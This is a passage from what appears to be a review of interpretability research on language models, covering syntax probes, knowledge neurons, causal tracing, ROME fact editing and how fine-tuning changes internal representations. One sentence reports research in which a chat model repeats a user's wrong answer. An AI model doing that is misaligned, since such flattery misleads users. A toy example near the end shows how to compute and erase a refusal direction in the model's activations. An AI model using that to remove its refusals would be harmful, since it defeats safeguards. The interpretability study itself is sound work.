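The comparison between models is less conclusive than the comparison within them. Most models found between 65% and 80% of the links and solved between 78% and 86% of the pairs, and ranges this narrow make a correlation hard to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's slope, calculated from the slope and its p-value, is about −0.03 to 0.30. A model with ten points more probe accuracy could therefore solve no more of the pairs, or three percentage points more. The study does show that the probe score is a poor way to predict which of two such models has the better grammar.

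Timing may explain part of the mismatch. A decoder chooses between "donate" and "donates" using the activation at "waiter". The structural probe reads the activation at the verb, which the model computes only after making that choice. So the link between "guests" and "donate" in the probe's tree can't have produced the choice of "donate", although the model may have used related information at an earlier token.

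Agarwal and colleagues go too far in arguing that their negative result makes it unnecessary to ask whether the models use the probed syntax. All 32 models could rely on the same syntactic information and differ in accuracy for other reasons, such as vocabulary. Hao and Linzen reversed BERT's choice of verb by changing the grammatical number encoded in its activations, and a correlation across models would not have revealed this effect.

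### "John promised Mary to leave"

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared probe results with model behaviour on the same sentences and included instruction-tuned models. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one to leave (object control), while in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John (subject control). A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

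The researchers wrote 48 such sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, with equal numbers of the two types. For every sentence, they measured how well three methods choose between the two people:

- For behaviour, they asked the model who leaves, or which of two paraphrases fits better, and compared the probabilities of the two answers.
- For the output-layer readout, they compared the scores that the word-prediction matrix gave the two names at each layer.
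- For the probe, they trained linear classifiers on the activations at the names and at "leave", in five combinations, and tested each on a sentence left out of training.

The table gives the average of the two behavioural formats and the best result for the other two methods:

| Model | Behaviour | Readout | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruct | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
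| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, base | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, instruct | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The models' answers never score higher than the readout, which never scores higher than the probe. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who leaves but do not use this information when they answer. The most striking case is Qwen3-14B Instruct, which chose the right paraphrase for only 58.3% of the subject-control sentences, while the probe identified the right person in all of them.

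The scoring method partly determines the order of the three columns, however. The behaviour score is an average over two formats, whereas the probe score is the highest across all layers and token combinations. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, which gives 200 probes, and the best of 200 independent random guessers would score about 0.70 on 48 sentences (somewhat less for real probes, which aren't independent). A score of 1.000 is well above that, but scores of 0.604 or 0.625 are hardly evidence of any encoding.

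The behavioural score of 0.583 is uncertain too. It represents 14 of 24 sentences, which is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 76%. Lu and colleagues report 95% intervals that are 0.23 to 0.42 wide.

### Unseen verbs and the order of the answers

A probe can solve this task by learning which verbs are like "promise" and which are like "tell". To rule that out, the researchers removed all sentences with a given verb from training and tested the probe on them. The test is demanding because all eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb. At layer 22 of Qwen3-14B Instruct, accuracy on subject control hardly changed, from 0.986 to 0.972. In the six smaller models it fell sharply, for example from 0.903 to 0.472 in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct and from 0.917 to 0.250 in the base version of Llama-3.2-1B.

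The largest gap in the study was for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, which answered only 0.250 of the subject-control questions correctly, while the probe scored 0.903. But that probe failed on new verbs, so its score doesn't show that the model represents who leaves. The study offers good evidence of encoding only for the 14-billion-parameter model.

In that model, the failure to use the information depends heavily on how the researchers asked for the answer:

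| Qwen3-14B Instruct | Object control | Subject control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| Paraphrase | 0.958 | 0.583 |
| Choice between two answers, both orders averaged | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| Choice between two labels, both orders averaged | 0.917 | 0.958 |

When Lu and colleagues averaged results over both option orders, the model did at least as well on subject control as on object control. They reject option order as an explanation for the gap, but the figures they cite come from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B Instruct. For the larger model, the score of 0.583 may largely reflect the prompt format. The model is also unreliable in at least one other format, since another scoring method gave 0.500 on subject control.

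### The ten-layer shift after instruction tuning

*Encoded but Not Decoded* also claims that instruction tuning harms the use of information more than its encoding, but this holds for only one pair of models, Qwen3-0.6B before and after tuning, and only in relative terms. Behaviour fell by 14.1% of its earlier value and probe accuracy by 11.2%, but in absolute terms the probe lost more (10.5 points compared with 8.4). In Llama-3.2-1B, tuning reduced probe accuracy by 23.0% and behaviour by 11.0%. In Llama-3.2-3B, probe accuracy fell from 0.958 to 0.750 while behaviour stayed at 0.708, and in Qwen3-1.7B behaviour improved.

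To find out where the information affects the answer, the researchers applied activation patching one layer at a time, using donor sentences of the same language and type. They compared how often correct and incorrect donors fixed a wrong answer. The lift in the table is the difference between the two rates on subject-control questions.

| Model | Best probe layer | Layer with the largest lift | Lift |
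| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18 to 20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruct | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

Patching worked best at or near the layer where the probe did best in the base models, but ten layers later in the tuned models. Lu and colleagues infer that tuning delays the point at which the model can use the information, leaving a stretch of layers before it where a probe can already decode that information.

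The evidence for a shift of this size is weak. Only Qwen3-0.6B appears in both versions, and its patching peak moved by six to eight layers. The rest of the ten-layer gap comes from the best probe layer, which moved down from 18 to 16. For subject control alone, the best probe layer in the tuned version was 19, which reduces the gap to seven. The researchers also began patching at the best probe layer, so they could not have found a peak in an earlier layer.

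In Qwen3-14B Instruct, there may be no gap between the layers where syntax can be decoded and the layers where the model uses it. Probes on layers 12 to 25 all scored above 0.9, including on unseen verbs, so layer 17 is only one of many layers with high scores. Patching already had nearly its full effect between layers 22 and 27. On object-control questions, correct donors did worse than incorrect ones at layer 27, by 0.42, which is hard to explain if layer 27 is simply where the model's output can use the information.

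Choosing a layer after seeing the results is a common problem in this work. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) calls it opportunistic to report only the layer where a structural probe's effect is largest. In one of its tests, two syntactic contrasts peaked at different layers in each of the 13 models. For its patching experiments, the paper chose a layer from the probe results alone, then measured the effect of patching only at that layer and the adjacent ones.

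### Unused structure or unusable structure

When a model answers wrongly but a probe answers correctly, the model may represent the structure but fail to use it. Alternatively, the probe may have found a pattern that correlates with the right answer but isn't in a form the model can use.

For the small models, the second explanation fits better because their probes relied on particular verbs. Lu and colleagues also steered Qwen3-0.6B Instruct's activations along the probe's direction, at strengths from −5 to 5. This changed none of the model's answers to the 18 subject-control questions it had got wrong. We would expect this if the direction mainly identified verbs, but it is only weak evidence about models whose probes pass the test on unseen verbs.

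For Qwen3-14B Instruct, the causal mask provides an argument for the first explanation. In the prompts that Lu and colleagues print, the sentence comes before the question, so its activations don't depend on the format as long as the text before it is the same. If the model answers correctly in one format and wrongly in another, it had the same sentence activations both times, and they were sufficient for a correct answer. The model would then be failing to use information in the paraphrase format that is available in usable form. The readout is weaker evidence against this explanation. At its best layer it scored no higher than the model's behaviour, but the word-prediction matrix is trained only on the last layer and may not suit earlier ones.

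Success in another format doesn't show that the model uses the pattern the probe found. To test this, a researcher could take several hundred pairs such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave", with many verbs, and present the options in both orders. She would train the probe and choose its layer on half the verbs. On the other half, she would swap only the part of the activations along the probe's directions between the paired sentences, at every token from "told" or "promised" onward, where the sentences begin to differ. As controls, she would swap the whole activations and, separately, the parts along other directions with as much variance.

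She would begin with a format in which the model answers correctly. If swapping the probe's directions changed the answer from John to Mary, and swapping the control directions did not, the model would be using the structure that the probe found. Its errors on the same sentences in the paraphrase format would then be failures to use that structure. If the answer changed only when she swapped the whole activations, the model would be relying on information outside the probe's directions, and the probe's perfect score would be little evidence of how the model decides who leaves.

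## Where factual knowledge is stored

A model can work out who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave" from the sentence itself, but to complete "The capital of Ireland is" correctly, it must draw "Dublin" from its weights. Research on factual knowledge therefore looks for locations in the weights as well as in the activations. Work on BERT led to the claim that a handful of neurons express each fact, and researchers have since tested several versions of that claim on decoders.

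### Fill-in-the-blank tests

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. They used a template to turn each fact into a sentence with the object missing, and BERT had to fill it in. They counted BERT as correct if it gave the right object the highest probability among about 21,000 candidate words. The test needs no trained probe, so the facts can't come from a probe's training data.

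The table shows BERT-large's percentage of correct answers on facts from Wikidata, a public database. The last column shows the score for always choosing the relation's most frequent object.

| Kind of relation | Facts | BERT-large | Most frequent object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One to one, such as "capital of" | 937 | 74.5 | 1.8 |
| Many subjects to one object | 20,006 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Many to many | 13,096 | 24.3 | 22.0 |
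| All | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 |

BERT clearly had information about individual countries and capitals, but for many-to-many relations it did little better than the frequency baseline. Petroni and colleagues caution that BERT may have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) negated fill-in-the-blank statements or put a misleading word in front of them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to a review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy drops sharply when researchers add negations or irrelevant statements. A correct answer to one template is therefore weak evidence that BERT will answer correctly in other contexts.

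### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the source of factual answers in BERT-base's feed-forward layers. Each layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The 3,072 numbers that the nonlinear function produces are the neurons. Each neuron has a row in the second matrix, called its value vector, and adds that vector to the output in proportion to the neuron's value.

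For a neuron whose normal value is $\bar{w}$, the attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $\alpha\bar{w}$. The method raises the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the answer. If only this neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.50 to 0.55 scores 0.05.

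The researchers computed the scores at the masked token for several wordings of each fact. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least about a fifth of the top score. Of these, they kept the neurons that most wordings shared, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13 out of 36,864 neurons, a number that is small largely because of this procedure.

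Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. For neurons chosen only for their high values, the changes were −1.47% and −1.27%. These are relative changes, so suppression would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the answer could easily remain BERT's first choice. The method for selecting a fact's neurons also favours those whose removal lowers the probability, so some of the drop is expected. Text that the researchers collected from the web provides better evidence. The neurons had an average value of 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the masked object, and 0.019 when the researchers had collected it for the subject alone and masked a random word.

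Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the word vector of the old answer from the value vectors of the selected neurons and added eight times the word vector of the new answer. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. The selected neurons can therefore influence the answer, but changing them usually didn't replace it.

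### Three runs of a GPT model

Meng, Bau and colleagues studied decoders in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally, and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". In the restored run, she keeps the noise but puts back one clean activation and lets the model compute the rest.

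The first two probabilities below come from an example for GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. The third is invented.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.923 |
| Corrupted | 0.001 |
| Restored at the last token of "Needle" | 0.554 |

The indirect effect of the restored activation is $0.554 - 0.001 = 0.553$, so one activation recovers 60% of the total drop of 0.922 caused by the noise.

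Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at a second site, in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues infer that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention later copies this information to the position where the model predicts the answer.

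Because of the causal mask, the activations at "Needle" can't depend on the words that follow, "is in the city of". Whatever the model retrieves at "Needle" has to be useful for many possible continuations, and the later tokens must select the city.

Most of BERT's knowledge neurons are in the top layers, but the BERT study examined only the masked position, where the model predicts the answer. Late layers also matter at the corresponding position in GPT, the end of the prompt, so the BERT and GPT studies disagree less about depth than they appear to. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced factual recall in four models, including the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in feed-forward parts, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention. The early site therefore also occurs in models that learn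 by restoring masked tokens with two-sided attention. Retrieval was more spread out in the diffusion models, although this may partly reflect how confident the models were in their answers.

### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

To test their account, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME. It treats the second feed-forward matrix $W$ of one layer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the average of the layer's neuron values at the subject's last token, over several texts that end with the subject. The researchers then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and change the matrix to

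$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*} ,$$

where $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, a key perpendicular to $k_*$ would return the same value as before, and a key that overlaps with it would return a partly changed one. An edit to the Space Needle can therefore spill over to landmarks with similar keys.

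The researchers tested several methods on false statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one, both with the original wording and when rephrased. It also shows the percentage in which the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects.

| Editing method | Original wording | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
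| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons barely changed the model's preferences. Editing the model with ROME worked nearly every time and left its answers about most similar subjects unchanged. But ROME changes an entire matrix using a vector fitted to the new answer, so its success is not evidence that a few neurons held the original fact.

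### Tracing does not show where to edit

On average, ROME's edits generalized best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which also had large effects in causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this match holds for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If it does, and tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing should work best at layer 5 for the first fact and layer 17 for the second.

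"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each fact at nine layers. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

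A ceiling effect explains part of this result. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more variance for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share explained.

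One suggestion is that many layers could store a given fact, though only some of them do. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit shows that the answer can be changed from that layer, but not that the original fact was stored there.

The traces also depend on the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), they pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the causal mask makes their clean activations identical through "Tower". The difference between layers 16 and 20 must come from the rest of the prompt or from the random noise, and can't mean that the model stores the fact in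 different places for the two wordings.

### The same method applied to grammar

If a few neurons are special because they hold facts, the search for knowledge neurons should find nothing similar for grammar. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this search to grammatical agreement in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. One test in BERT used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where replacing "those" with "that" would be ungrammatical.

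The search found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these", "those" and other plural words, such as "two" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural one. The neuron's effect seems to depend on which words tend to occur together as well as on grammar.

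These neurons were mostly in BERT's top layers, like the neurons for facts, and the search singled them out about as clearly. The method can therefore find a few influential neurons for a pattern that isn't a fact, so finding such neurons is not in itself evidence of stored knowledge. The results don't show that the neurons for "those" and "Dublin" are the same.

Suppressing agreement neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the correct and incorrect word. Niu and colleagues also found agreement neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, but suppressing them had a weaker effect in LLaMA-2, where each neuron makes up a smaller part of the network. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The evidence supports the claim that some neurons shift the probabilities of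 certain words, but not the stronger claim that a few neurons hold a fact.

ROME has a different weakness. After an edit, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 produced the edited statement as intended in at least 96% of cases, but the change often didn't extend to closely related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

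Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use instead of knowledge. The toothache example supports this well, because the two phrases mean the same thing. The reversed statement about Rome is a harsher test. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the two directions of a fact need separate edits, which suggests that the model stores them separately. How much a failed reversal counts against ROME depends on whether "knowledge" requires both directions.

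### Training text and the place where a fact appears

Unlike the investigators in these studies, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) controlled the text their models learned from. In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

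They also trained a nearly linear probe on the last layer to predict the employer from the position just before the first fact, when the model has little to go on except the person's name. The results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, in percent, were:

| Training text for each person | Probe for employer | Correct answers, all facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One biography | about 2 | 9.7 |
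| Five, with different wording | 5.5 | 41 |
| Five, with different wording and order | 99.9 | 96.6 |

The model trained on one biography per person could predict the facts in the original text almost perfectly. Its weights therefore contained the employer, but the information became decodable only just before the employer's name appeared in the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the model learned to derive the employer from the preceding facts, such as the birthday and university. A model trained on varied texts connected each fact directly to the person's name. The position where a fact becomes decodable therefore depends on the training text, even when the architecture and the fact are the same.

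They also trained models similar to BERT. No matter how varied the biographies were, these models could answer questions about the other half of the people only if the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as a month, day and year. A likely reason is that a masked model can often restore "Menlo" from the neighbouring word "Park" without using the person's name, while a decoder has to predict "Menlo" from the words before it. The fill-in-the-blank and knowledge-neuron studies used only one-word answers, so they tested BERT on the kind of fact that suits masked models best.

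This comparison controls for the training text, but it changes the objective and the attention pattern together. The earlier results of Petroni and colleagues can't separate these influences. BERT-large scored 32.3% on the Wikidata facts and Transformer-XL, a next-token model, scored 18.3%, but BERT-large had trained on about thirty times as much text.

### Facts in instruction-tuned models

Recent tracing studies find a similar division by depth in chat models. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) used chat-style prompts with six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the question's tokens mattered in the early and middle layers, while later tokens mattered after about two thirds of the depth. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 factual prompts in each of six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The effect was most concentrated in Qwen3, earliest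 in Llama and most spread out in OLMo 2, so the right depth may differ between chat models.

Post-training seems to leave the locations of factual knowledge largely unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found this for Llama 3.1 8B, although the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14. That six-layer shift is hard to interpret because rewording a prompt can move the peak by eight layers.

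A chat model may recall a fact less well than its base model even if the fact is stored in the same place. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models to list every correct object for a subject and relation. The base model scored 0.68 when completing text, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.57 through its chat interface.

Feed-forward layers are also only part of how a model answers a factual question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that retrieve the answer, and separate heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. A chat model could therefore retrieve the right answer and still repeat the user's wrong one.

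The claim that holds up best for chat models is that early and middle feed-forward layers help retrieve facts about a subject, and that changing these layers can change the answer. Editing methods increasingly reflect this broader view. *Moir* edits six layers in each model and acknowledges that the weights in the traced layers don't store facts in isolation. The title of another recent paper, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), makes a stronger claim. Such redundancy would explain why an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little.

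## What fine-tuning and instruction tuning change inside a model

Most of the encoder findings describe BERT before fine-tuning, although people nearly always fine-tuned it before using it. In 2020, two groups tested whether fine-tuning preserved the linguistic information that probes had found in BERT. The same question applies to post-training in chat models, which changes a base model's behaviour much more.

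### Fine-tuning BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: natural language inference, answering questions by marking a span in a passage, and parsing. They then repeated the edge-probing experiments. The scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed labels and false ones.

| Probing task | Original BERT | Change after inference | Change after questions | Change after parsing | Change in an untrained BERT |
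| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −18.19 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −6.15 |

Most changes were small losses, and even two fine-tuning runs on the same task can differ by about 0.7 points. The one clear gain was on constituents after training on parsing, a closely related task.

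Merchant and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer by comparing the original model with the fine-tuned one. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. After fine-tuning on natural language inference, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The question-answering model resembled the original up to layer 7, while the parser began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. Training only the top two layers gave nearly the same accuracy on natural language inference as training all of them.

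Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found larger changes in some cases. They fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on tasks that included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. They used one linear probe to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The table shows the change in this probe's accuracy in layers 7 to 12, in percentage points, with either the classification token or the average over all tokens as input.

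| Model and fine-tuning task | Classification token | Average of all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, grammaticality | +4.73 | +1.45 |
| BERT, film reviews | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa, grammaticality | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | −7.22 | −4.87 |

In the lower layers, no change on this probe exceeded 2.5 points. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have brought existing information to the classification token, the position that the classifier reads. The gains after training on grammaticality may not reflect new grammatical knowledge, because the fine-tuned classification token did not clearly beat a plain average over the original model's tokens. In RoBERTa, the classification token also spread its attention over more of the sentence in the last three layers.

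The losses are harder to interpret because Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information about word order had disappeared or had only stopped being linearly decodable. Fine-tuned encoders predicted masked words worse than the originals. The researchers swapped the original layers back in and found that the damage was again in the last layers.

### Why a small output layer leaves most of BERT alone

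A classifier with two labels reads one activation $C$ through a matrix with two rows, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If $p_1$ is the probability of the first label and $y_1$ is 1 when that label is correct and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C} = (p_1 - y_1)(w_1 - w_2).$$

Every example therefore pushes $C$ forward or back along a single line in 768-dimensional space. The push shrinks as the classifier becomes confident and correct, and the loss does not depend directly on any other token in the last layer. Mosbach's classifiers had one more small layer before the labels, so the direction could vary between examples, but the gradient still entered BERT at one token. The top layers can already use whatever the lower layers have written to the residual stream, so a modest change near the top is often enough. Merchant and colleagues add that gradients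 tend to weaken as they pass down through the layers.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) observed across five tasks that fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but otherwise largely preserved the examples' relative positions.

The parser fits this explanation too. Its output layer scores links between words, so the training signal arrives at every token, and the changes reached much deeper into the model. But Merchant and colleagues trained the parser for 20 epochs, while BERT is usually fine-tuned for only a few, so longer training could also explain the deeper changes.

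### Instruction tuning on sixty tasks

Post-training does not add a new output layer to a decoder. When developers fine-tune on example conversations, the loss compares every word in the vocabulary at each token of the reply, so the argument about a single line does not apply. Many researchers still expect post-training to change what a model expresses but not what it knows. If they are right, information and directions from the base model should still work in the tuned model, and a small intervention on the base model should bring out the tuned model's behaviour.

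Ordinary probes seem to support this view. In *Can probing classifiers reveal the learning by contact center large language models?*, Nathan, Kumar and Ingle (2024) tuned models on instructions about customer-service calls. People rated 87% of the tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama's replies as acceptable or better, compared with 39% for a general instruction-tuned version. Yet on nine probes for properties of the calls, such as pauses and who is speaking, the tuned model averaged 67.50 and the general one 67.51. On the swapped-words test that Mosbach's team used, the score fell from 85.6 to 76.8.

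Nathan and colleagues suggest that the improvement may lie in how the model decodes its activations into text. That can't be the whole explanation. The model computes its replies from its activations, so if the method of choosing tokens stays the same, a large change in the replies requires a change in the activations or in the final word-prediction matrix. The nine probes evidently tested properties that had little to do with the improvement.

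Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in another paper titled *Layer by Layer*, did not choose properties in advance. They tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language tasks at once and, for comparison, tuned a separate copy on each task alone. If the multi-task model processes translation prompts much like the translation-only copy does, it presumably contains what that copy learned.

They compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. With one prompt per row in the matrices $Y$ and $Z$, and $K_Y$ and $K_Z$ the centred versions of $YY^{\top}$ and $ZZ^{\top}$, the similarity of two models is

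$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_Y K_Z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_Y K_Y)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Z K_Z)}} .$$

The similarity score equals 1 if the prompts are arranged the same way relative to one another in both models. The untuned Llama was already similar to the specialists for sentiment and paraphrases, but much less so for translation, summarization and coreference. After Llama was tuned on all the tasks, its similarity to the specialists was high for nearly every task in layers 10 to 15 and stayed fairly high up to layer 32. The tuned model's activations also began to spread over more directions in layers 10 to 15.

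Representations became task-specific from about a third of the way up the model, much lower than in BERT after training on natural language inference. Lu and colleagues inferred a later shift from patching, though they measured when a patch affects the answer.

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen call layers 1 to 9 "shared" because in those layers the multi-task model was less similar to the specialists than the untuned Llama was. They infer that the multi-task model had learned more general representations. A simpler explanation is that it had more time to move away from their common starting point, since it trained for up to 100,000 steps and the specialists for at most 10,000. The experiment also covers only one base model and only supervised training on benchmark tasks, not preference training.

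Another limitation of CKA is that it stays the same if one model's activations rotate as a whole, so two models can have a CKA of 1 even though a direction taken from one is useless in the other. This matters for the view that post-training changes only expression.

### Computing a direction and testing its transfer

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. For truthfulness,

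$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the activation for statement $s$ at a chosen layer and token, and $D_{\text{true}}$ and $D_{\text{false}}$ are sets of true and false statements. Nothing in this formula requires training. The same subtraction with harmful and harmless requests gives a candidate direction for refusal.

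Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that the averages are as follows.

| Average activation | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True statements | (4, 1) | (5, 3) |
| False statements | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Difference | (4, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Harmful requests | (2, 2) | (3, 6) |
| Harmless requests | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Difference | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |

The base and tuned models' truth directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while their refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.24. To test transfer by steering, a researcher adds the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations. Adding (4, 0) to the average activation for false statements gives (5, 2), which is 1 unit from the average for true statements, compared with 4.1 before steering. Adding (1, 0) to the average activation for harmless requests gives (3, 2), which is still 4 units from the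 average for harmful requests.

She can also erase a direction, which sets every activation's coordinate along it to zero. If she erases the tuned model's refusal direction, harmful and harmless requests have the same average, about (1.4, −0.4). If she erases the base model's direction instead, the averages are (0, 6) and (0, 2), so the two kinds of request can still be told apart in the tuned model.

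A probe may transfer between models even when steering fails. In the tuned model, harmful requests average 3 along the base direction (1, 0) and harmless ones average 2, so a probe could separate them if individual activations didn't vary much. A study that tests only probes may therefore overstate how much two models share.

### Facts, truth and refusal in Llama 3.1

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies these tests to Llama 3.1 8B and two models made from it: Meta's instruct version and a version that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on its Tulu 3 examples. The paper repeats most of the tests on Mistral models, with similar results.

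One study compared where base and instruct models store facts, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". The models had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". The study patched activations from the true statement into the false one, one layer and token at a time, and mapped how far each patch moved the answer toward "TRUE". On seven sets of statements, the correlation between the base and instruct models' maps ranged from 0.98 to 0.998.

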